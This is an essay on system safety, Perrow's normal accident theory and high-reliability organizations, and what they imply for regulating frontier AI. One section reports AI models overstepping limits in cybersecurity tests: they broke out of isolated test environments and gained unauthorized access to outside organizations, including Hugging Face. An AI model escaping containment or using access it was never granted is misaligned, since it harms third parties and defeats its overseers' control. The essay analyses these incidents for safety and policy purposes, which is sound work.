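# System safety theory and the regulation of artificial intelligence

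## What system safety is and what forms regulation takes

System safety is a branch of systems engineering concerned with keeping systems from causing unacceptable losses. American aerospace engineers began it in the 1950s, when they were building missiles and military aircraft too complicated to make safe by checking the parts one at a time. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and organizations that run the machinery. Researchers have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence, and some have tried to get it into law.

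### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact from the surface. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a board to find out why. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the most likely sequence of events.

Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that signaled contact with the ground. The software had to cut the descent engines as soon as one leg touched, because more than about 50 milliseconds of further thrust could tip the lander over. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 meters, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt made the sensors give a brief false signal. The software read each sensor a hundred times a second and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. In most ground tests, the false signal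 lasted long enough to count. The engine cutoff became active only at 40 meters, but nothing cleared the stored touchdown before then, so the software shut the engines off at that height. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 meters per second, compared with 2.4 in a normal landing.

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, uses the case to argue that an accident can happen without any part failing. According to *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), the noise from the legs was normal and expected, the software responded to the signal as its specification required, and the engines stopped on command. Each part met its own requirements, but the parts interacted in a way the designers had not accounted for, and this destroyed the lander. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which something breaks.

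JPL's reviewers put it a little differently: they wrote that the software was "not properly implemented". Both descriptions hold, depending on which document one takes as the specification. The requirements for the whole lander did forbid any use of the sensor data until just before landing. Whoever carried those requirements over into the specification for the software left that sentence out. So the programmers satisfied the document in front of them, and the tests, which followed the same document, had no reason to catch the error. (Even the original sentence did not mention the false signals that it was there to guard against.)

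The cause is also only probable. The lander sent no data during its descent, and JPL could not exclude six other explanations it rated plausible, including a landing on ground that was too steep or rocky. The board still had little doubt about the engine explanation.

### Reliable parts and safe systems

In engineering, reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. An engineer can work out how reliable a valve is by looking at the valve, but Leveson (2013) points out in *An Introduction to System Safety* that it is meaningless to talk about the valve's safety without knowing where it sits and what depends on it. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) gives the example of a gun that fires every time someone pulls the trigger, which is as reliable in a crowded mall as in an empty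 desert but less safe in the mall.

A system can be safe or reliable without being both. A chemical plant that meets its production quota every day while poisoning the neighborhood is reliable but unsafe. An operator who ignores a written procedure is unreliable, but may prevent an accident if the procedure is wrong. Sometimes increasing one property reduces the other. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but the higher pressure does more damage when it bursts. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) reports that nuclear plants of the Chernobyl design have a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years.

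The difference matters because the remedies differ. The usual way to make a system more reliable is redundancy, meaning a spare for each part that might break. This works well against random breakage, but it would not have saved the lander, because a second computer with the same software would have shut the engines off at the same moment.

### Loss, accident, hazard

A *loss* is any outcome that the people with a stake in a system find unacceptable. System safety engineers have always counted more than deaths and injuries as losses. The lander hurt nobody, but NASA lost the spacecraft and the data it was going to collect. An *accident* is the unplanned event that causes the loss, in this case the crash.

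A *hazard* is a state of a system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For the lander, the hazard was having its engines off while it was still high above the ground. On Mars the surrounding conditions are always bad enough, because gravity pulls the lander down. In other systems, a hazard may not lead to a loss. A cloud of toxic gas from a chemical plant injures people only if they are downwind, and if nobody is, engineers call the release an incident instead of an accident.

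Leveson deliberately defines "hazard" narrowly. In air traffic control, the hazard is two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation. The system never needs to be in that state, and its designers can help prevent it. Flight itself doesn't count as a hazard, even though any aircraft in flight could crash, because avoiding it would mean keeping every plane on the ground.

The remaining term, *sociotechnical system*, means a technology together with the people and organizations that build, run and oversee it, and the incentives and rules they work under. The lander's sociotechnical system included NASA's budget, JPL's managers and the main contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics. NASA wanted a landing for roughly half of what its previous Mars lander had cost. To meet that target, JPL ran the project with a small team and relied on the contractor's own management, which left JPL's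 line managers with almost no view of the work. Shortly before the landing, a team of JPL experts listed a false touchdown signal among the things that could go wrong, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing reassured them. A tight budget does not by itself cause a sentence to be left out of a specification, but it leaves fewer people who might notice the omission.

### Where the field came from

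The lander repeated a pattern from forty years earlier. In the 1950s, when the US Air Force was developing its first intercontinental missiles, each engineer was responsible for the reliability of his own component, and problems at the interfaces between components went unnoticed. Within eighteen months of the Atlas F missiles entering service, four of the 71 blew up in their silos during testing. Leveson notes that the Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but these missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to problems in design, operations and management. The next missile, Minuteman, was the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety program.

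NASA took up system safety after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. In 1968, Jerome Lederer, who ran safety for the crewed program, included the attitudes of top management, public sentiment, and the effect of the legal system on accident investigations in his list of what system safety covers. According to Leveson, NASA later replaced much of this with ordinary reliability engineering.

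A second line of work came from people who studied industrial disasters. The sociologist Barry Turner read eleven years of official inquiries into accidents in Britain, and argued in *Man-made Disasters* (1978) that disasters incubate for years, as warning signs pile up and an organization misreads them or gets used to them. The catastrophes of the 1980s gave this approach a larger audience. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, cite Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Challenger space shuttle as cases in which technical and organizational failings have to be understood together.

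Three theories dominate later work. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, holds that some systems are so complex, and their parts affect one another so quickly, that serious accidents are to be expected. Researchers on high-reliability organizations study exceptions such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where people run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, to learn what those people do differently. Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats an accident as the result of inadequate control somewhere in a hierarchy that runs from the legislature down to the machine.

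### The same vocabulary for AI

These terms carry over to AI with little change. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses Leveson's definition of a hazard word for word and describes an AI system as a combination of technical artifacts, human agents and institutions. On that view, a trained model is one component of the system, and its test scores describe that component, just as a failure rate describes a valve.

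Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, give an example similar to the lander. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model tells cases apart.) Developers built a model to identify patients who needed extra care, using past medical costs as a proxy for how sick each patient was. In the United States, less money goes to the care of Black patients than to that of white patients with the same conditions. The model therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, although its developers had been worried about bias and nothing in the software had malfunctioned. Kroll and colleagues conclude that good scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment are necessary but cannot establish safety on their own. They extend this conclusion to large general-purpose models, where it is more debatable because much more of what the system does happens inside a single component.

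Kroll and colleagues also reject treating AI as a possible catastrophe in its own right, which they regard as a distraction from harms in existing systems. Many of the people who write AI safety bills, by contrast, are mainly concerned with catastrophe. Someone can accept everything system safety engineers teach about the lander and still disagree with Kroll and colleagues about which losses to worry about.

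### What a safety rule can look like

A legislature can choose among several kinds of rules to improve safety in a dangerous industry such as chemical manufacturing.

- A rule can prescribe a technology: every storage tank must have a certain type of relief valve. Inspectors can check this easily, but the rule is only as good as the regulator's knowledge of the right equipment.
- It can require a result, such as a ceiling on the concentration of a toxin at the plant's fence, and leave the means to the firm. For this to work, somebody has to be able to measure the result, preferably before it has killed anyone.
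- It can require risk management. The firm must study its own hazards, write down how it will control them, and then do what it wrote. Scholars call this management-based regulation.
- It can require a license, backed by inspection. The plant may not open until an agency has approved it, and inspectors return afterwards with the power to close it.

Real regimes combine these forms of regulation. An American nuclear plant, for example, needs a license, and the operator has to meet technical standards and run its own safety programs to keep that license.

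The distinction between developer duties and sector-wide institutions matters more for AI. A *developer duty* applies to each company and covers what it does with its own products. A *sector-wide institution* oversees or serves the whole industry, such as a licensing agency, an inspectorate, an accident investigator, or an incident reporting system. Licensing requires an institution to grant the licenses, while a duty to manage risk can exist with little more than a prosecutor who could sue to enforce it.

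In discussing where to draw a system's boundaries, Leveson notes that the designers of a chemical plant can prevent a release of gas, but they don't control how close to the plant people build houses or how an evacuation is run. Local and state governments control those things, so a law that bound only the plant would not address them, however well the plant complied. Similarly, a company can learn from its own near misses, but it will not hear about a competitor's unless someone has the job of collecting and circulating reports of them.

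### Frontier models and the question about the law

The AI laws relevant here apply to a small group of companies, called *frontier developers*, that train *frontier models*. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, summarizing a contract and answering questions about chemistry. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, legislators use measurable quantities instead, usually the computing power used in training and the developer's revenue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither threshold depends on the setting in which the model is used, which is the first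 thing a system safety engineer would ask about.

These laws typically require a developer to have a *safety protocol* (some statutes call it a framework), which is a written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. This looks much like what system safety engineers have demanded since Minuteman, but the resemblance does not show that anyone took the idea from them. Similar ideas may have arisen independently within the field itself. *Barry Turner* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023) quotes one observer who sees no sign that Perrow had come across Turner's work and thinks he arrived at many of the same ideas alone. Showing influence requires more specific evidence, such as a drafter who cites the theory or a witness who urged it on a committee. By that standard, which parts of the three theories reached AI law, and why those parts?

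## Normal accident theory and what it implies for regulating AI

Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, and came to believe that better training and better valves would not have been enough to prevent it. He used the term *normal accident* for an accident that arises from unforeseen interactions of failures and is to be expected given the system's design. Such accidents can be rare. Perrow compared them to dying, which is normal although each person does it only once. He argued that if serious accidents are inherent in the design of some technologies, the public has to decide whether it wants those technologies at all.

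### Three Mile Island

At the plant, in Pennsylvania, a primary loop of water under high pressure carried heat from the reactor core to a secondary loop, whose steam drove the turbine. On 28 March 1979 the secondary loop's pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a purification unit and caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but two valves that workers had left shut after a test two days earlier blocked their flow. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were shut.

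The heat had nowhere to go, so pressure rose in the primary loop. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. Its indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. All of this took thirteen seconds, according to Piccard (2011), whose *Book Review* summarizes Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant.

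No instrument showed the water level in the core. The operators could see the water rising in the pressurizer, a tank that protects the pipes from shocks. Standard procedure was never to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency water supply. But the core was losing water, and part of it melted.

The presidential commission mostly blamed the operators. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) disputes this. Operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had cut back the water in 1977, as the Three Mile Island operators later did, and experts at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, could not agree on whether that was a mistake. After the accident, the manufacturer told operators to keep the water running. Within months this proved dangerous at another plant, and the instructions were changed to be closer to the old ones.

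### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's argument rests on two properties of a system. The first, *interactive complexity*, means that failures can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. It can come from components that serve two subsystems, unfamiliar feedback loops, and instruments that measure a condition only indirectly. Having many parts does not by itself make a system complex in this sense. An assembly line has thousands, but its interactions are *linear*, meaning that they follow the expected sequence or are at least easy to see.

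*Tight coupling* means that parts affect one another quickly and with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. The steam generators in the Babcock & Wilcox design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 and 30 minutes in two designs by other manufacturers.

The argument then goes as follows.

1. No equipment, design or operator is perfect, so in a large system several small things are wrong at any given time.
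2. If the system is complex, some of these faults will eventually combine in a way that nobody has listed. The possible combinations are nearly limitless, so training cannot cover them.
3. The operators will not understand what is happening at first, and will tend to read it as some fault they already know.
4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage will spread before they work it out.

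Both properties are necessary. In a complex but loosely coupled system, people have time to figure out what went wrong. In a tightly coupled but linear one, they can recognize the fault and use a response prepared in advance. Perrow placed industries on a grid accordingly, and Piccard gives these examples:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
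| **Loose coupling** | The post office | Research and development firms |

Perrow also thought that organizations running systems that are both complex and tightly coupled faced contradictory demands. They need central control, because one operator's improvisation can disrupt the rest of a tightly coupled system, but they also need operators who are free to improvise, because complex systems produce situations the manual does not cover. He did not believe that any organization could meet both demands.

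### Adding safeguards

The obvious response is to add more protection. But a safeguard is also a part, and it can fail or interact with other parts. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a safety committee had insisted on adding some zirconium sheet metal as a precaution. A piece tore loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The political scientist Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, made the same complaint about regulators who added safety devices wherever they could, since each device interacts with the rest of the plant. (Leveson does not accept that added controls must make a system more dangerous.)

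Safeguards can also share a weakness. Suppose a plant has three safeguards, each of which fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 100 × 100 × 100 times, or once in a million. But if a shared cause, such as a power cut, disables all three once in every 1,000 times, the chance of losing all three is 0.001 from the shared cause plus about 0.000001 from coincidence. The total is roughly one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than if the failures were independent. A fourth safeguard on the same power supply would hardly change it.

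Engineers know about shared causes and design against the ones they can think of. Perrow's claim is that a complex plant always contains others.

### Abandon, restrict, or tolerate

Perrow proposed judging a technology by its potential for catastrophe and how hard it would be to do without. He would abandon technologies that are very dangerous and fairly easy to replace, including nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He would restrict those that are somewhat less dangerous or harder to replace, such as some marine transport and DNA research. He would tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants, air traffic control and mining. After the Fukushima disaster, Perrow (2011) still argued that regulation and design help but that some systems are "just too dangerous to exist".

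A company cannot do this sorting through its own safety plan, because the plan takes the decision to build the technology as given, while Perrow first asks whether anyone should build it. Answering that question means weighing harm to bystanders and future generations against what society would lose without the technology, and a company that sells it is badly placed to judge either.

A company can loosen coupling within its own product, for example by making an AI agent wait for approval before it acts. But it has limited control over how many banks and hospitals come to depend on the same model, and if it holds back, its competitors may not. A body with authority over the whole industry would have to set limits on scale, coupling or use. California's computing threshold imposes additional duties on developers who train models above it, but doesn't limit how large those models can be.

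The plan also covers only hazards that somebody has thought of. Training for nuclear operators had the same gap, since they practiced for the accidents the designers had anticipated.

Perrow granted in his 1981 article that better training, a reformed regulator and closing plants near large cities would reduce the more ordinary kinds of accident. He also wanted operators to bear the cost of the risks they create. He suggested that a propane truck driving through a city should carry enough insurance to pay for a few buildings destroyed in an explosion.

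### What AI researchers made of it

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), the legal scholar Maas argued that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Operators cannot see how the system reaches its outputs, and when something goes wrong it may be unclear whether a sensor, the training data or an attacker caused it. Networked systems can also act faster than a person can intervene. Monitors and automatic shutoffs add parts that can fail unnoticed, and people may trust them too much. Maas made an exception for uses such as criminal sentencing, where outputs pass through slow human institutions before they take effect.

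He advised reducing coupling and opacity where possible, limiting a system's speed or autonomy outside its intended setting, and sharing incident reports. He also wanted people to deploy a variety of designs, which would address the problem of shared causes.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turned the grid into a checklist. An assessor scores a system's coupling and complexity and looks up the risk in a table. If the risk is medium or higher, the assessor should look for ways to simplify the system around the AI component and put it under more central control. The advice to centralize control is in tension with their own summary of Perrow, in which centralizing a system makes it more tightly coupled.

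One of their worked cases also shows how hard it is to list harms in advance. They estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage, but later added a note that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) argued in *Viewpoint* that the AI of the time was complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected that to change, and it has, now that companies run models as agents in large teams. They added two factors to Perrow's: availability, because far more people can obtain a model than a reactor, and incompleteness, because people use models that are right only some of the time.

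They wrote that "Abandoning AI is not an option", and neither of the other papers proposes doing so. Maas comes closest to Perrow, proposing limits that a regulator could impose. Much of the other advice is for those who build or deploy the system. All three papers cite Perrow, so his influence on AI research is well documented. But they drop his most drastic recommendation, and their citations do not show that he influenced any statute.

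### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of an isolated environment. They had gone on to reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. (Five years earlier, Williams and Yampolskiy had written that AI was not believed capable of escaping the simulations used to test it.)

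The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which the company's Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). In September the company reported a fourth case, according to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

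For these to count as normal accidents, several failures should have combined unexpectedly, baffled the people in charge, and spread too fast to stop.

The OpenAI case partly fits normal accident theory. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw while OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for a test. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had broken in but did not at first know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The speed of the incident fits the theory less well. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, an average of under three a minute, though there may have been bursts. The relief valve at Three Mile Island, by comparison, was open for 140 minutes. OpenAI's technical report also concludes that the company's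 production guardrails would have detected the incident, so a remedy already existed.

Anthropic's cases look even more ordinary. The company called them a containment failure, meaning that the test environment was not properly sealed, and contrasted them with OpenAI's, according to *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026). Perrow would have been wary of this explanation, because he thought companies always prefer an accident with one fixable cause. Babcock & Wilcox said much the same about its valve. But outside security experts also concluded that companies need stronger operational controls, according to *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls* (Simmons, 2026).

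On balance these were mostly ordinary lapses, with some features of a normal accident in OpenAI's case. They better fit Perrow's account of how warnings get lost. Babcock & Wilcox engineers wrote a memo after the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, and it was still circulating inside the company when the same thing happened at Three Mile Island. The nuclear industry later founded its own body to pass on such lessons. Anthropic found its incidents only after a competitor had published its own incidents.

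There may also be too many reports to read. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents by late September. Perrow described a nuclear regulator that required reports from every plant but had no workable system to analyze them.

### Is the theory testable?

An accident at a complex, tightly coupled plant seems to confirm the theory, but if there is none, a defender can say that the plant hasn't run for long enough. This is roughly how Perrow explained the small number of nuclear catastrophes by 1984. Even an inevitable accident may not happen within the life of the plant, so Shrivastava and colleagues, quoted by Williams and Yampolskiy, call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes". In *Beyond Body Counts*, a review of Perrow's book, Kelman asks how far experience will make interactions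 less unexpected. If it does, an industry can become less complex in Perrow's sense without changing its machinery.

The theory also covers few accidents. American nuclear plants were filing about 3,000 event reports a year. By the estimates Piccard cites from the book, about a tenth of these were accidents, and only 5 to 10 percent of those, or 15 to 30 a year, were system accidents, Perrow's other name for normal accidents. Even Three Mile Island is a debatable example, because an engineer at another utility had described the mechanism in a report that reached the regulator sixteen months before the accident. Perrow answers that such a report stands out only in hindsight, because it arrives among thousands of others. This is fair to the operators, but it supports sorting reports better at least as much as it supports closing plants.

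Defenders of the theory can reply that Perrow's subject was catastrophe, and that a rare kind of accident may still cause much of the harm. His own classification of technologies gives this reply little support. His 1984 book put chemical plants among the technologies to tolerate, and that December a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed about 2,000 people immediately.

A better reply is that, according to the theory, accidents that baffle operators should be more common in the top right corner of the grid than elsewhere. Researchers could check this if they scored each system before anything went wrong. The political scientist Scott Sagan later tested the theory against the record of American nuclear weapons.

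Shrivastava and colleagues reply, and Williams and Yampolskiy agree, that as years pass without an accident, people take shortcuts and daily practice moves away from the written procedures. This does little harm until an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely, which they no longer know how to do. On this account, an accident becomes more likely as the gap between procedure and practice grows, and an inspector can look for that gap.

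## High-reliability organizations and safety culture

Perrow studied accidents, but in the mid-1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started with organizations that seemed bound to have accidents and mostly didn't. They came to call these *high-reliability organizations* (HROs). If other organizations could copy how HROs worked, there would be less reason to abandon the technologies Perrow thought too dangerous to keep.

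Karlene Roberts, one of the founders of the project, describes its start in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The group held a one-day workshop aboard the aircraft carrier USS Carl Vinson and invited managers from the US air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The managers decided that they all faced much the same problems. Formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because the researchers didn't yet know enough to ask good questions, so they went and watched people work.

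### On the flight deck

For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed the aircraft carriers Carl Vinson and USS Enterprise, under four captains, through training and across the Pacific. The crews were young and largely inexperienced. Half the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months.

When a plane lands on an aircraft carrier, its tailhook catches a cable, and four engines below deck control how hard the cable pulls. Separate teams set the engines by hand for the weight of each plane. If the setting is too heavy, the hook can tear out, and if it is too light, the plane can roll off the deck. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen in on the settings, and two stations repeat them. Experienced listeners react at once to any departure from the routine, even though they don't follow every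 word. By April 1987, planes had made 250,000 of these landings on the Enterprise, which took about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Veterans estimate that the whole fleet had six or seven serious errors in twenty years.

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck who sees a danger has a duty to halt flights without asking a superior first. Officers may criticize the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly praise one who was right.

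Rochlin and colleagues credit the constant turnover with some of this success. Everyone is always either teaching or learning a job, and newcomers question habits that a settled crew would stop noticing.

Air traffic controllers achieved their safety record differently, by staying in the job for years and following fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart, that leave room for mistakes. Roberts describes the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as so closely tied to its owner, its state regulator and local politics that understanding it would take a large team from several disciplines.

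### The five traits

The psychologist Karl Weick, an early member of the Berkeley group, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld to reduce the case studies to five traits. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) lists practices that go with these traits.

- *Preoccupation with failure.* People report every mistake and anomaly, and study near misses closely. They take a long run without trouble as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
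- *Reluctance to simplify.* Managers hire people with unusual training, rotate them through jobs and hold adversarial reviews, so that a strange reading gets more than one explanation.
- *Sensitivity to operations.* A small group keeps track of the whole system at all times, and checks whether known inputs explain what it is doing.
- *Commitment to resilience.* Teams rehearse surprises. They practice forming a new group on the spot and combining familiar procedures in new ways.
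- *Deference to expertise.* In an emergency, the decision goes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. In routine work the hierarchy still decides.

The 1999 version called the last trait "under-specification of structures". *High-Reliability Health Care*, which applies the list to hospitals, describes the aim as finding small problems while they are still easy to fix.

An organization can lose these traits quickly. The American submarine USS Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing boat in 2001, partly because two crew members did not question their captain, although their jobs required them to. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of a foundation for patient safety in anesthesia, the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours.

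### Outside watchers and money for slack

Accounts of the five traits tend to leave out the conditions these organizations worked under. Roberts reprints Gene Rochlin's 1993 criteria, by which an HRO must stay reliable to be allowed to operate at all, and outsiders notice and criticize any decline almost immediately. La Porte and others from the same school have stressed that this pressure also helps managers. The public dreads a release of radiation or a midair collision so much that an organization can put prevention ahead of efficiency and still get steady funding and political support.

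The money pays for spare capacity and training. On a carrier, some units normally work below capacity so that they can take over if another fails, and most officers can do several other jobs. Crews also train for months before a deployment. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier whose training the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise in mid-ocean, and the risk to people and equipment was visibly higher. They add that the Navy is reluctant to say it isn't ready until conditions are already bad.

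### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

No American nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to support the Berkeley group's view. Scott Sagan examined the record for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found far more close calls than the lack of accidental detonations suggested.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired incorrectly and sent the crews of nuclear-armed interceptors to their planes for takeoff. An officer had to drive onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

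In 1968 a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber over Thule so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the early-warning radar there. If one of the bombs had gone off, it might have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, which would have looked to commanders like an attack. The case illustrates Perrow's argument that safeguards can create new ways for a system to fail.

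Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better. He also found that organizations often hid near misses or explained them away, and so learned less from them than HRO theory would predict. La Porte replied that his group had described how some organizations performed so well, and had never said that good organization could prevent every accident.

Leveson and colleagues point out that the same history can be read as evidence that the military was lucky or that its defenses worked, and that neither school offers a way to decide between these readings. The officer on the runway illustrates the problem, because he improvised under pressure, as HRO researchers would hope, but he had to only because a safeguard had gone wrong. Still, Sagan's cases show that a long record without a catastrophe is weak evidence that an organization controls its hazards.

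### Do the lessons carry over?

Leveson and colleagues' more basic objection is that HRO researchers treat reliability and safety as the same thing. People's decisions can interact to cause an accident, as the Mars lander's parts did. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium, different people had made decisions about the ship, the harbor, the cargo and the timetable without knowing how their choices would interact.

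Front-line workers' right to stop an operation works best where stopping is always safe, which affects how far an organization can push decisions down to them. A sailor on an aircraft carrier can safely halt a landing because the plane flies around again, usually through empty sky. But at busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing to avoid one hazard have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, because they could not see the whole system.

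The critics also doubt that the organizations studied were hard cases. La Porte and a coauthor had written that people in HROs "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) contrasts this with the Space Shuttle, which NASA flew with more than 3,000 waivers in force, each permitting flight despite a possible unresolved problem. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences, whereas NASA gave Shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a deadline for the space station.

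The researchers picked organizations with good safety records and looked for what they had in common. This method cannot show that the shared practices caused the good records, because organizations that had accidents may have done the same things. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities.

Roberts concedes that most HRO research still selects its cases by their success and that researchers have never agreed on a definition. She finds it disconcerting that "HRO" has become a marketing label. But she thinks Rochlin's criteria draw fairly clear boundaries. The criteria are based on what an organization has to achieve and the pressures on it, rather than on how many accidents it has.

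The fieldwork also answers some of the criticism. Rochlin and colleagues found that nobody, on or off the ship, knew every task needed to fly the aircraft safely, so "almost everything" can only have been true of the crew as a group. Crews had to learn to handle jets and angled decks at sea, with no manual to follow. And peacetime was not always calm. Dulac and colleagues cite the grounding of the Enterprise as a sign of what combat stress does, but according to Rochlin and colleagues it happened near San Diego, and a difficult exercise that combined two into one may have contributed. (This reply has a cost, since the Enterprise was one of the two ships they had studied.)

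Even critics such as Dulac and colleagues write that aircraft carriers have a very strong safety culture and that other organizations should copy much of it. Their stronger objection is to generalizing from carriers, and it applies especially to AI. A carrier's crew changes constantly but its technology changes slowly, whereas an AI developer replaces its technology every few months, before anyone fully understands the previous version.

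### Culture is hard to install

*Safety culture* means the shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organization responds to danger, bad news and dissent. The term spread after Chernobyl, and companies soon began trying to build such a culture. The sociologist Susan Silbey warned in 2009 that engineers tend to treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system.

Kroll and colleagues take up this warning in their 2026 paper, where they describe culture as growing out of an organization's history and distribution of power. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the decision will stand only if the organization has already accepted that it may have to take a loss. Otherwise people reargue the question every time, usually with a deadline approaching.

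Appointing an official critic doesn't solve this. In experiments on group decisions, an assigned devil's advocate has had little effect when the other members saw the dissent as a formality. Before the 1986 launch that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, engineers were allowed to speak and repeatedly objected that the weather was too cold for the rockets, but NASA launched anyway.

The software industry offers a better model. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, use an "error budget", which limits how much a service may fail. When a service exceeds the limit, they can hold back new features. Executives can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and leads to a written review. Kroll and colleagues think this works because management committed itself in advance and because outages hurt the company in the long run. Where safety goes against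 a company's interests in both the short and the long run, they expect outsiders will have to impose the commitment.

### Applying the theory to AI

Dietterich, a computer scientist, argued in 2018 that people and AI systems working together in dangerous settings should form a high-reliability organization. He wanted AI systems to watch for anomalies and near misses, combine several different models in case one has a serious flaw, and pass problems to the person best able to handle them.

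He also argued against deploying AI where the organization around it cannot be reliable. His example was face recognition at 15 public events in South Wales, where police correctly identified 234 wanted people but received 2,451 false alarms, about 91 percent of all alarms. A police force might manage that many false alarms if staff checked every match, but an officer wearing a camera could not while facing someone who may be armed. This advice is close to Perrow's advice to restrict some technologies, and it applies more to the user of the system than to its developer.

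Dietterich's last proposal is the most doubtful. He suggested that AI should monitor the human team for overconfidence or complacency and have the power to halt operations. This would give a machine the sailor's authority. It would also raise the problem of the crossing runway again, because stopping is not always the safe choice. A hospital that depends on a system may be unable to switch it off without causing harm.

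Kroll and colleagues start with organizations that failed and list "unlearned lessons" from past disasters. Three of these lessons concern how an organization treats its own people and the information they have.

Under business pressure, Boeing cut back safety work on a new subsystem for its 737 MAX airliner. It told regulators that the subsystem had worked well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. Kroll and colleagues see the same pressure in AI companies that reward staff for releases and growth and give safety reviewers no veto.

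Constant time pressure can also undermine safety. The US Navy has lost only one submarine at sea since it began SUBSAFE, its program to keep submarines watertight. That submarine, the USS Scorpion, sank in 1968. The Navy had shortened its overhaul and left out safety-critical work to return it to service sooner, though nobody has established why it sank. At Chernobyl, managers delayed a safety test until late at night so that the reactor could keep supplying power to factories with production quotas to meet. The night shift then ran the test without recognizing how dangerous the reactor's condition had become.

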